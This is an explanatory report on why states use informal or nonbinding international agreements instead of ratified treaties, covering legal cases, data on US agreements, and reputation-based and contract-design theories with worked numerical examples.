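# Why states choose informal rather than formal international agreements

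## What counts as an informal agreement, and how common such agreements are

An informal agreement is any understanding between states short of a ratified treaty, from a signed communiqué to a spoken promise between leaders. Two American bargains show this range. George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding agreement with Russia to reduce nuclear weapons, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one and the US Senate also wanted a treaty. The two countries ratified one, which took effect in 2003. In September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xi and Barack Obama promised each other that neither government would support the online theft of trade secrets. They published no joint text, but the White House described the promise in a fact sheet and Beijing did so in its own account of the visit. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway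 2023) treats any agreement underlying those two statements as still undisclosed.

### From ratified treaty to tacit restraint

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on the state. In the United States, it requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

American presidents have long been able to bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement, which rests on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. International lawyers call it a treaty because it binds the country under international law. The political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, counts it as informal, though at the formal end of the range, because it spares a government the ratification fight. Both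 usages are reasonable, but they produce different counts of informal agreements. The figures below include executive agreements among binding agreements.

The next type is the signed nonbinding text. It can be hard to tell from a treaty because it may have numbered articles, a date of entry into force, a termination clause, and even a procedure for disputes, but the parties do not intend it to create legal obligations. Examples include the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which eased relations between the Western and Soviet blocs, and the Artemis Accords of 2020 on space exploration. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was just as elaborate but unsigned.

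A joint communiqué is looser and often reads like a press release. Governments issue one at the end of a meeting to record what they agreed or what they intend to do. Most are forgettable, but in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 the United States and China pledged nonaggression and respect for each other's sovereignty, which opened the way to diplomatic relations.

Some informal agreements have no shared text and consist of parallel unilateral statements, in which each government announces what it will do and expects the other to match it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms control treaty in 1979 but never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets did the same. Ronald Reagan repeated the pledge in 1982 and 1985, while attacking the treaty and accusing Moscow of violating it.

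An informal agreement can be an oral promise with no published statement, and it can concern major matters. Lipson points out that the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by informal agreement.

Tacit restraint lies at the far end of the range. One state holds back because its rival does, and each signals this through its conduct. Lipson cites George Downs and David Rocke, who define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's choices through behavior instead of diplomatic exchange. Lipson also warns against seeing cooperation everywhere, since two states may each be doing what suits them regardless of the other. A country that forgoes a weapon because it cannot afford one, for example, is not restraining itself for another state's sake. This report uses "unwritten forbearance" to mean mutual restraint without an agreed text, whether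 it rests on an oral promise or on conduct alone.

### Unwritten and nonbinding are different things

It is tempting to read this range as a single slide from binding to nonbinding. The law does not work that way.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines a treaty in Article 2 as an agreement that states make with each other "in written form and governed by international law". It may consist of one document or several, and its title makes no difference, so a memorandum or an exchange of letters can qualify. Bradley and colleagues explain that the drafters meant the phrase "governed by international law" to exclude nonbinding agreements.

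The words "in written form" limit only which agreements the Vienna Convention covers, and Article 3 expressly preserves the legal force of agreements that are not in writing. A binding agreement creates a legal duty to perform it, and a breach can entitle the injured state to reparations or countermeasures. A nonbinding agreement has none of these consequences, even if it is in writing.

The classic case of a spoken statement binding a state concerns Greenland. On July 14, 1919, the Danish envoy in Christiania (now Oslo) told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen. The envoy added that Denmark was confident Norway would make no difficulties over Danish plans for the whole of Greenland. Ihlen promised to look into it. Eight days later he told the envoy that Norway would make no difficulties, and wrote a one-sentence minute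 of the conversation.

In 1921 Norway refused a Danish request to confirm the promise in writing, and in 1931 it proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1933), the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled the occupation unlawful by twelve votes to two. The judges thought it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply binds a country when its foreign minister gives it on the government's behalf, in response to a foreign diplomat's request, on a matter within the minister's province. They did not need to decide whether Ihlen's words completed a swap with Denmark over Spitsbergen, because the promise bound Norway either way.

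Sixty years later, the opposite situation arose between Qatar and Bahrain, when one signatory said a signed document was never meant to bind. The two Gulf monarchies had quarreled for decades over islands and sea boundaries, with Saudi Arabia mediating. In December 1990, at a summit in Doha, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes of their consultations. The minutes allowed the parties to take the matter to court if Saudi mediation did not succeed by May 1991. It did not, and Qatar sued in July.

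Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of talks. Its foreign minister said he had never intended to conclude a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed one to take effect on signature. In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*, the International Court of Justice (1994) declined to consider what the ministers had intended. They had signed a text listing commitments their governments accepted, which was enough to make it a binding agreement. The vote was 15 to 1. Judge Oda dissented because he thought the documents did not allow Qatar to go to court alone.

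Bahrain's argument about registration also failed. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before a UN body. Qatar had waited six months to apply for registration. The International Court of Justice held that late registration or non-registration does not affect whether an agreement is binding. Two states can therefore bind themselves by a text they never register, though they could not invoke it before the Court.

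The Qatar judgment fits poorly with the way many governments decide whether a document is binding. The United States and Britain look mainly at what the parties intended, while others look at the text, subject and context, whatever the signatories had in mind. The two tests usually give the same answer, but Bradley and colleagues describe some exceptions. In the 1990s the United States thought certain defense memoranda with Australia, Canada and Britain were binding, but all three partners thought they were not. The United States denied that the Iran nuclear deal was binding, while Iran insisted that it was.

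Drafters try to avoid such confusion by choosing verbs carefully. The State Department advises negotiators to use "should" or "intend to" in a nonbinding text instead of "shall" and "agree". Yet 45 percent of the formal nonbinding agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected use "shall". The figure is 56 percent among those without an express statement that they are nonbinding, where the verb might affect whether the text is read as binding.

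There is still no agreed test for telling informal agreements from formal ones. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on one under the French jurist Mathias Forteau. In remarks that the Council of Europe published, Forteau told European legal advisers that the aim was to clarify existing practice, and that governments might need something more practical to tell the two apart. On June 5, 2026, Rolf Einar Fife presented the Commission with five draft conclusions on nonbinding agreements that its drafting committee had provisionally adopted (Fife 2026).

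### How common informal agreements are

In 1991, Lipson called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation, long before anyone had assembled a broad count. Bradley and colleagues built the first databases of nonbinding U.S. agreements, which together contain more than 3,000.

More than 800 of the agreements are joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department, nearly all public but never before gathered in one place. The other 2,400 or so are formal nonbinding agreements. Eleven agencies had substantial collections of these online. For the rest, the researchers filed 23 Freedom of Information Act requests and sued the three least responsive departments: State, Defense and Homeland Security. The agreements came from 34 agencies. The Defense Department accounts for 540, the Energy Department for 318, and the State Department, despite its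 responsibility for American diplomacy, for only 252.

Informality is not confined to minor subjects, as the breakdown by main subject shows.

| Main subject | Joint statements | Formal nonbinding agreements | Binding executive agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 28% | 14% | 25% |
| Finance, trade and investment | 19% | 24% | 14% |
| Environment, conservation and energy | 11% | 21% | 9% |
| Science, space and technology | 13% | 9% | 9% |
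| Nonproliferation | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| Law enforcement | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The low defense figure in the middle column probably reflects secrecy more than a small number of agreements. The Defense Department identified about 6,000 documents that might answer the request but had handed over only several hundred by the time the study went to press in 2023. A government lawyer told the researchers that the department makes "many hundreds and hundreds" of nonbinding agreements every year. The true total must therefore be far above 3,000.

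Growth over time is harder to establish. The number of nonbinding agreements in the databases rises, especially from the late 2000s, and by 2016 they were beginning to outnumber binding ones. But agencies have digitized fewer of their old records, so part of the rise may only reflect more complete recent records. The decline in binding agreements is more certain, because the executive branch had to report them to Congress. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year, George W. Bush 230 and Barack Obama 148. Treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Clinton to about five under Obama.

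Other evidence, most of it testimony, also suggests that nonbinding agreements are becoming more common. Nearly all the American officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies relied more on nonbinding agreements than before. Most of the officials and scholars they surveyed abroad reported the same trend, though the Dutch respondent was a clear exception. The Mexican respondent said that 70 percent of the agreements sent to the foreign ministry for review are now nonbinding.

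Since September 2023, US agencies have had to report significant nonbinding agreements as well as binding ones. The Government Accountability Office (2026), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has published its first review of the new system. According to Lawfare (2026), a publication on national security law, the State Department reported 311 agreements between October 2023 and March 2025. That total does not show which kind is becoming more common, because it combines binding and nonbinding agreements and the reporting rules exempt the Defense Department's nonbinding ones.

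None of these counts covers the least formal agreements. Bradley and colleagues left out oral agreements and any others without a joint text because it would be impossible to collect them all. Nobody knows how often states rely on spoken promises or matched restraint.

### Why make a weak promise weaker?

Governments keep making agreements that lack some or all of a precise text, a signature, a vote in parliament and a legal duty, even on matters as serious as nuclear weapons. This is surprising because no world police force makes a state keep its word, and international courts depend largely on the consent of the governments before them. A state that wants its partner to perform should therefore want all the support it can get.

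Officials act as if it matters whether an agreement is binding. Putin would hardly have held out for a binding text if he thought it added nothing. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that her office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. Even where legal enforcement is unlikely, Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, breaking a binding agreement may damage a state's reputation and provoke its partner to retaliate in kind. If binding agreements are somewhat more credible, states that choose nonbinding ones must gain something else by doing so.

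Lipson argues that informal agreements put less of a state's reputation at stake, which makes them easier to revise or abandon. Other scholars treat the choice as a problem of contract design, in which weaker law can be preferable because it is easier to negotiate and to adapt when the future is uncertain. A third explanation is that informality lets leaders bypass legislatures that could block a treaty and leaves strong states freer to act. The last is that two adversaries can restrain themselves without any agreed text, as long as each can see what the other is doing and respond to it.

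## The reputation view: informal promises put less at stake

Lipson's explanation starts from the fact that no court can enforce agreements between states the way it can enforce a contract between companies. Two companies that sign a contract know that a judge can make either one perform or pay damages if it breaks the contract, and they bargain with that in mind even if neither ever sues. Even when governments let a court or an arbitrator hear a dispute, the ruling mostly serves to justify limited retaliation by the injured state. At most, the violator has to withdraw and give up the benefits of the agreement. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson therefore calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole".

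Within a country, the legality of a bargain matters a great deal. A whiskey dealer in Al Capone's Chicago could not take a defaulting buyer to court, and it took a criminal organization to enforce such deals. Ten years later the same sale was ordinary commerce. States, like bootleggers, must always enforce their own bargains, whatever the legal status of the text.

### What a treaty adds

On this view, a government that signs a treaty is telling its partner and any onlookers, in a form they all recognize, that it takes this promise especially seriously. It stakes its reputation on keeping its word. If it breaks the promise, other governments will be slower to make deals with it, its partner may retaliate, and some may conclude that it makes promises to deceive. A government has the most at stake when senior officials make specific written promises in public and the state gives them its fullest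 approval, and less when few people know of the promise or junior officials made it.

Governments make sacrifices to protect their reputations. Lipson found that nineteenth-century states that had defaulted on foreign loans moved to settle with their creditors when they considered borrowing again. In the late 1970s, the Carter administration first supported and then opposed NATO's deployment of the neutron bomb, after key European leaders had backed it publicly and suffered considerable political damage. The administration then kept to its next missile plan, the Pershing II, despite rising protest in Europe. Lipson interprets this as an attempt to repair its reputation.

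International courts matter to the reputation view mainly because they make a breach more damaging. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional wisdom that formal dispute settlement does this because a tribunal rules authoritatively that a government broke its word and publicizes the violation.

States stake less of their reputation on an informal agreement than on a formal one. Each side gets a weaker guarantee from the other but keeps more freedom for itself. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the states are to keep their promises with less reputation at stake.

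### When a promise can enforce itself

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, worked out when an agreement can survive with no outsider to enforce it. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of its expected gain from continuing. Lipson applies this to states. Whether a state complies depends on what it would gain immediately by cheating, what it would lose later, how much it cares about those later losses, and how the violation would affect its reputation.

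A simple game with illustrative numbers shows the calculation. In every period, two rival states each choose whether to hold back or cheat. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets 5 for that period. Once either state cheats, the other never holds back again.

The answer turns on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a state values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year counts as 2.7 today. At 0.2 it counts as only 0.6. Writing δ for the discount factor, the two choices are worth:

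- Holding back for good: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

A state does at least as well by holding back as by cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Cheating gains the state 2 today but loses it 2 in every later period. When δ = 0.5, the later losses have a present value of 2, so the state is indifferent. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a rival who holds back, R is the payoff from mutual restraint and P is the payoff from mutual defection.

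Now suppose the two states write the same bargain into a treaty, and that a state which cheats on a treaty suffers a one-time reputation loss of 1 because other governments trust it less. Cheating then yields 4 instead of 5, and the threshold falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, even though the rival retaliates exactly as before.

The treaty therefore changes the outcome for states with a discount factor between one third and one half, which would keep a treaty but not an informal promise. Less patient states would break either one, and more patient states would keep either one. Because a treaty adds no restraint on a more patient state but would still damage its reputation if circumstances changed and it wanted to get out, that state has reason to stake less by choosing an informal promise. However, a state rarely knows how patient its rival is. Most governments are unsure about both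 their partner, which favors a treaty, and their own future circumstances, which favors an informal agreement.

The threshold of one half is also optimistic, because the game assumes the harshest possible retaliation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, see few if any cases in which a state has responded to a violation by ending the treaty and refusing ever to make a similar one. They illustrate one possible reason with a group of oil producers that abandons its production limits after one member cheats. Some time later, the cheat points out that it has already been punished and that everyone is losing money, so the others have good reason to agree to new limits. If they can all foresee this, the threat to punish forever is not believable. With the payoffs above, if both sides return to restraint after two periods of retaliation, the threshold is about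 0.62 for an informal promise and 0.37 for a treaty. Milder retaliation makes both harder to sustain, and in this case it makes the treaty's extra deposit more valuable.

### Four reasons to stake less

Lipson lists four reasons why states choose informal agreements, all of which involve avoiding either staking their full reputation on a promise or the work of making a formal one.

Governments sometimes avoid a visible pledge because making it would do them too much harm. Other states treat a treaty as evidence of settled policy, so its terms can become a precedent in later disputes. A trade treaty between two estranged governments could also imply that each recognizes the other. Such governments may trade through a third country's ports to avoid a direct contract. Long-time adversaries usually begin talks informally and at a low level for a similar reason. The Cuban missile settlement of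 1962 was informal partly because some of its terms were too sensitive to put on paper. In each case, informality lets the states cooperate on one matter without conceding anything on others.

The same premise explains why governments may avoid ratification. A ratification vote does much to make a treaty credible, because the debate shows how deep the national support is and draws in legislators, officials and private groups who will later help sustain the agreement. A government that needs less credibility can skip the vote. In January 1991 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States and the European Community had dropped the idea of a special treaty on mergers and other competition issues, which would have been too complicated and would have needed the approval of Congress and the Community's member states. Instead, they discussed regular meetings, better exchange of information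 and a means of settling disputes. The two sets of regulators would be dealing with each other on these matters for years, so each could expect to suffer if it stopped cooperating, and that prospect provided some of the credibility that ratification would have given.

The third reason is the need to act quickly and quietly. Careful drafting and formal approval put more of a government's reputation at stake, but they also take time, which a government in a crisis may not have. Acting quietly lowers the stake more directly, because only people who know about a promise can think worse of the government that breaks it. Lipson notes that secret treaties resemble informal agreements in this respect, however solemn their wording.

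Finally, a state may want room to change the agreement or walk away. This matters most when nobody can tell who will gain from the agreement in a few years, because prices, technology or the military balance may shift. States can limit the risk within a treaty by giving it a short life, adding a right to withdraw, or allowing a party to suspend some of its obligations in an emergency. Withdrawal clauses are meant partly to reduce the damage to reputation, since a state that leaves by the agreed procedure has not broken its word. Informal agreements, which Lipson calls "willows, not oaks", go further and leave nearly everything open to revision.

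The main example is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries whose members agree to limit production. These limits are central to the members' economies, but the members set them informally so that they can adjust them as the market moves. In late 1983, a communiqué restated a ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and a reference price of $29 a barrel. The method has changed little. Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026) reports that seven members of OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, met online on November 1 and agreed to keep their targets unchanged for December, a decision announced in a press release.

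If the theory is right, states should prefer treaties where conditions change slowly and a breach is easy to see. Lipson thinks nuclear arms control fits this pattern. Large weapons systems take years to build and modern surveillance can detect them, so each side can estimate what it will give up over the medium term by accepting a limit. By his account, American and Soviet negotiators always aimed for formal documents with full ratification, and the two countries' observance of the unratified SALT II treaty was their only major informal arms control agreement.

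This comparison helps Lipson's case because oil quotas and missile limits are both vital to the states concerned, so the importance of the subject cannot explain why one group chose communiqués and the other treaties. But two well-chosen cases are weak evidence, and Koremenos (2014), a political scientist who studies how states design agreements, knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas.

### Where reputation gives out

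A good reputation brings benefits in later dealings, so it matters little to a government focused on the present. Suppose a crisis raises the payoff from cheating in the game from 5 to 21. An informal promise then holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.90, and the treaty's reputation cost of 1 lowers that threshold only to 0.89. Even this small difference overstates the treaty's advantage, because the reputation cost consists of lost future deals and so shrinks as the government cares less about the future.

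Lipson finds it paradoxical that states seal military alliances with treaties, since treaties are weakest when war is near. Edward Grey, the British foreign minister, described the dilemma in 1906. Britain's entente agreements with France had led the French to expect support in a war, and if Britain disappointed them, "the French will never forgive us". But Grey also found the prospect of joining a European war "horrible". Lipson accepts that states often do fight beside their allies, but he argues that when they have a lot to lose, they decide mainly on short-term gains and losses, and the treaty has little influence. Solemn wording does not protect a treaty either. Iraq and Iran agreed in 1975 that their frontiers were "inviolable, permanent and final", and Saddam Hussein later declared the agreement void.

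*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, challenges the conclusion that law must be powerless where security is at stake. It argues that scholars have counted only one harm to a state that violates a treaty, the loss of future treaties, and proposes another, that other states come to see the violator as a security threat. Lipson allows for something similar, since a broken treaty can make a state look like a deceitful enemy. This harm could matter more in a crisis than the loss of future treaties, because other states might respond at once by arming or forming alliances. But the violator would still weigh it against whatever it hoped to gain or feared to lose.

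The game also assumes that each state knows when the other has cheated, but tacit and oral promises are often so vague that the parties cannot tell a violation from permitted conduct. The CIA and Mossad, the American and Israeli intelligence services, exchange information and also spy on each other. The two countries have signed informal agreements to set limits, beginning with a secret one in 1951, yet the line between tolerable spying and betrayal remained unclear. Most people would say that Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied on his own country for Israel, crossed it, but lesser cases are harder to judge.

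Vagueness weakens both retaliation and reputation, because neither the victim nor anyone else can be sure that a state has cheated. If the rival in the game has an even chance of recognizing each act of cheating, the threshold for an informal promise rises from one half to two thirds. Vagueness can also lead a state to retaliate against conduct that its partner honestly thought was allowed, destroying an agreement that both wanted to keep.

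OPEC shows that precise terms are not enough to prevent cheating. Its quotas are numbers, so overproduction is much easier to distinguish from compliance than a breach of an oral promise between spies would be. But OPEC has no body with the power to act on a breach. Its founders gave it an enforcement section, which had effectively gone by 1964 and formally disappeared in 1966. In 1989 *The Economist* ran an article on the group headlined "A Confederacy of Cheats".

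IntelliNews reported in 2026 that Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia had promised to comply better with OPEC+ limits but had failed to make the extra cuts needed to offset their earlier overproduction. As the theory would predict, they kept their role in the group after breaking this informal promise, and all three were still among the seven countries that set the December targets. The United Arab Emirates, which felt that it had sacrificed too much, quit OPEC on May 1. A presidential adviser told Reuters that it left chiefly because its quotas had kept output well below capacity.

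### One reputation or many?

The reputation view also depends on how widely a broken promise damages a state's reputation. Downs and Jones think many scholars are wrong to write as if each state had a single reputation, which a breach of any agreement would damage with every partner. States comply much more reliably with some agreements than with others, and it would be irrational for their partners to ignore the difference. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organization planned around the US payment record with them.

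Downs and Jones argue that a breach changes expectations about another agreement only if two conditions hold. Complying with both agreements must become harder or easier for similar reasons, as when a recession makes two trade agreements harder to keep. The state must also value the second agreement no more than the one it broke. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker reportedly lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that any Germans wondered whether the United States would still defend them, because nobody thought Washington valued the two commitments equally. NATO's members likewise fought together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia during a trade dispute over bananas.

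States sometimes punish a violation in one area by withholding cooperation in another. Downs and Jones argue that such sanctions are usually coercion rather than evidence that a state has a single reputation. A government worried about a partner's reliability would cut back where it was itself most exposed, whereas governments imposing sanctions choose the area where they can hurt the violator most.

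If they are right, a treaty puts less reputation at stake than Lipson supposes. If only half the expected damage to reputation occurs, the penalty for cheating on the treaty in the game falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.43, much closer to the 0.5 threshold for an informal promise. Reputation also protects weak states least, though they need it most, because a state's major partners learn little about its reliability when it breaks its word to a minor one.

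Lipson's theory is compatible with much of this. It already allows that some violations do more damage than others. It requires only that breaking a treaty does more harm than breaking an informal promise among the partners who matter for similar deals, so a breach of a fishing agreement need not ruin a country's reputation. Two rivals that expect to negotiate over weapons for decades meet that condition. Downs and Jones themselves expect reputation to work best in trade and security, where the same shocks tend to affect many agreements, and worst in human rights and the environment. They conclude that reputation matters, "just not so much as some might like," but also concede that governments may not track their partners' records as finely as the argument requires.

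Nobody has settled how much breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation. In an essay on the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who gives reputation a central place in explaining compliance, Brewster observes that reputational concerns, if strong enough, can make it rational for any state to keep a wide range of agreements. That flexibility is attractive, but it is also a weakness, because without an independent measure of reputational damage, a scholar can always explain a kept promise by assuming the damage would be large and a broken promise by assuming it would be small.

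## The design view: weaker law can be the better bargain

Lipson mostly asks how much one government should stake on a promise. From about 2000, a group of lawyers and political scientists considered the same choice in terms of both parties' combined interests. Two states that want a deal can decide how binding, detailed and enforceable to make it, much as two companies settle the clauses of a contract. These scholars reason that if the states choose a weak form, it is probably worth more to them jointly than a strong one. On this view, a nonbinding text is not necessarily a failed treaty, and Guzman (2003) objects to treating it as "second-best" in *The Design of International Agreements*.

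### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures an agreement's strength on three dimensions. Obligation means the commitment legally binds states, so others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means the wording leaves no doubt about what states must, may or must not do. Delegation means states have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or even make new rules.

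Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. An agreement that scores high on all three is hard law, and it becomes soft law when states weaken any of them. These are some of the ratings that Abbott and colleagues give:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
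| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Accords (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven; spheres of influence | Low | Low | Low |

Formal agreements can also be soft law in this sense. The ozone convention is a ratified treaty, but it is soft because its terms are vague and no outside body has much authority to apply them. Even the nuclear treaties that Lipson uses to illustrate formality fall a little short of hard law, because Washington and Moscow did not let a court interpret them.

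Guzman uses "soft law" more narrowly, to mean only nonbinding agreements. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues that an agreement is either legally binding or not, with no half-law in between. He treats how much an agreement requires and how states monitor it as separate matters.

### What hard law costs

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the scale, used it in a companion article to explain why states often prefer soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack 2010) summarizes their argument. Hard law makes promises more credible, can take effect in national courts, and can provide a tribunal to fill gaps that the negotiators left. States should therefore want it where cooperation is very valuable and cheating would be likely and harmful. But they also have to weigh contracting costs, sovereignty costs and uncertainty.

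Contracting costs are the time and effort of reaching an agreement. They rise with the number of parties, doubt about the facts, political sensitivity and the difficulty of ratification. They also rise with the strength of the commitment, because governments bargain harder and longer over words that will bind them. States can save some of this effort by weakening the obligation, for example through exceptions or wording that encourages action rather than requiring it, or by leaving the hardest points vague.

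Sovereignty costs are what a state gives up by accepting outside limits on matters it regards as its own. Delegation is likely to raise these costs more than the other dimensions do, because a court may later interpret the text in a way the state never expected. The US–Soviet arms treaties fit this explanation. Both governments accepted precise and binding limits on their most important weapons, but neither would have wanted foreign judges ruling on them.

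States are reluctant to fix a rule before they know how it will work, so they may agree on general terms first and add detail later. The 1985 ozone convention contained mostly general commitments. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

But uncertainty can also lead states to delegate more. The founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wrote vague competition rules and let European courts and officials work out what they meant. Only states willing to lose some sovereignty can do this, and the two superpowers would not accept that loss.

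Stronger law can also do harm after states have agreed to it. In an article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin point out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the weaker system that preceded the WTO, was strong enough to sustain widespread trade liberalization. They warn that stricter law changes what domestic interest groups know about trade commitments and how they mobilize, which could make further liberalization harder.

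### When a stronger promise lowers the value of a deal

Guzman doubts that a desire for flexibility can explain nonbinding agreements, since two states that fear being stuck can write a way out into a treaty. Governments' dislike of risk doesn't explain much either. A nonbinding text makes it easier for a state to get out, but also for its partner, and a state with many agreements can tolerate a few that go badly.

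Guzman's own explanation, the loss avoidance theory, starts from what happens after a breach. When a court makes one company pay damages to another, the victim gains what the violator loses, so together they lose only the legal fees. Sanctions between states rarely work this way. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, its reputation would suffer around the world, but the United States would gain little. Retaliation such as a trade sanction usually hurts both countries.

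A treaty therefore deters some breaches but makes the rest more damaging to the two states combined, and they have to weigh these effects before they sign. As in the earlier game, a treaty helps only if the states would keep it but break a weaker agreement. If one of them would break even a treaty, their combined loss would be smaller with the weaker agreement.

Guzman illustrates this with a dispute settlement clause in an agreement on environmental policy. Each of two countries gets 5 if both comply and 0 if both cheat. If only one complies, it loses 5, and the other gets an amount that varies with events such as an economic shock. Guzman assumes that this amount is the same for both countries, so they either both comply or both cheat. Without the clause, there is a 50 percent chance that they comply, so each can expect 2.5.

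The clause allows a tribunal to declare that a country has broken the agreement, and that country then loses reputation worth 2. If this raises the chance of compliance to 60 percent, each country can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. Both countries are then worse off than they would be without the clause, even though compliance has improved. At 70 percent, each can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9, and the clause is worth having. It breaks even at about 64 percent.

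The same arithmetic applies to the choice between soft and hard law. In an example with invented numbers, a deal is worth 100 to two states jointly if both keep it and 0 if either breaks it. A breach also brings sanctions that impose a joint loss of L. If the risk of a breach is p, the deal's expected joint value is 100 × (1 − p) − L × p.

| Form | Risk of breach | Joint loss from sanctions | Expected joint value |
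|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 20% | 10 | 78 |
| Hard, with a small effect on conduct | 15% | 80 | 73 |
| Hard, with a large effect on conduct | 5% | 80 | 91 |

A hard agreement that cuts the risk of a breach from 20 to 15 percent is worth 5 less than the soft one. If it cuts the risk to 5 percent, it is worth 13 more. The two are worth the same when the risk of breach under the hard agreement, p, is about 12 percent (100 − 180p = 78).

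On the design view, even states that strongly fear a breach should want the strongest guarantees only if those guarantees would change what their partner does. A treaty is therefore a poor choice for two states that expect to break it anyway.

A stronger form might not even reduce the risk. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of contracts between individuals that coercive sanctions crowd out the parties' own reasons to cooperate. They explore whether too much outside enforcement could do the same to agreements between states. If it does, a treaty will provide less deterrence than a government expects.

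### Why states do not simply promise to pay

In the illustration, the hard agreement with a 15 percent risk of breach is worth less than the soft one only because no one receives the 80. If the breaching state paid the 80 to its partner, the hard agreement would be worth 85, and both states could be better off choosing it. Two governments trying to get the most from a deal would therefore seem to have good reason to include money damages.

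States almost never promise to pay compensation if they breach an agreement, and Guzman admits he cannot explain why. Governments may think that payments would not deter a breach, or may find it politically difficult to pay them or to accept money for a broken promise. They may also expect a state that breaks an agreement to refuse to pay. This is the most serious problem, because someone would have to enforce the promise to pay as well.

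The main exception supports that suspicion. Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, typically require a government to compensate a foreign investor whose property it expropriates. An investor who wins an award can often ask courts in other countries to enforce it against the government's commercial property there. A state whose rival has secretly built missiles has no such remedy, and it is hard to see what sum would make up for the lost security.

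States have some substitutes for cash. If one side stops complying, the other can stop too, which relieves it of the burden of its own obligations and deprives the violator of the benefits. Guzman regards this as a kind of transfer and suggests that this may be why states usually accept it as enforcement. The WTO goes further and lets an injured country raise tariffs against a violator, but only up to the level of the continuing harm and only until the violation ends. The injured country gets nothing for past harm, and the tariffs hurt it as well.

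Guzman argues that states choose weak agreements because sanctions destroy value, but takes it as given that states do not adopt damages, which would preserve it. This is a serious gap in the theory. If politics or distrust keeps states from adopting damages, it may also explain some of the weak agreements that Guzman attributes to efficient design.

### Letting a leading state revise the rules

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) offers four explanations for soft law, one of which is loss avoidance. The simplest of the other three is coordination, in which each state will follow a rule as long as the others do. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, 27 maritime authorities use common procedures to inspect ships for safety and pollution. Once they have agreed on the procedures, none has much reason to depart from them, so a binding text would add little.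 A nonbinding text is often less trouble because specialist officials can conclude it without the approvals a treaty needs.

Guzman and Meyer concede that this does not explain when states will choose soft law, because a treaty would work just as well. They say the same of agreements that each state keeps for fear that the other will stop complying. The United States and Canada have complied with their 1909 treaty on boundary waters largely for this reason. The threat of the other side's noncompliance would have worked without a treaty, but a treaty does not weaken it and gives some protection if one country's interests change.

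The delegation theory explains more about when states should prefer soft law. It concerns rules that may go out of date, not giving a court authority over disputes, as its name might suggest. Changing an international agreement often requires every party's consent, so one government can hold up a change that would benefit the group as a whole. Guzman and Meyer think soft law helps because a state can depart from it with less damage to its reputation, not because it is formally much easier to amend.

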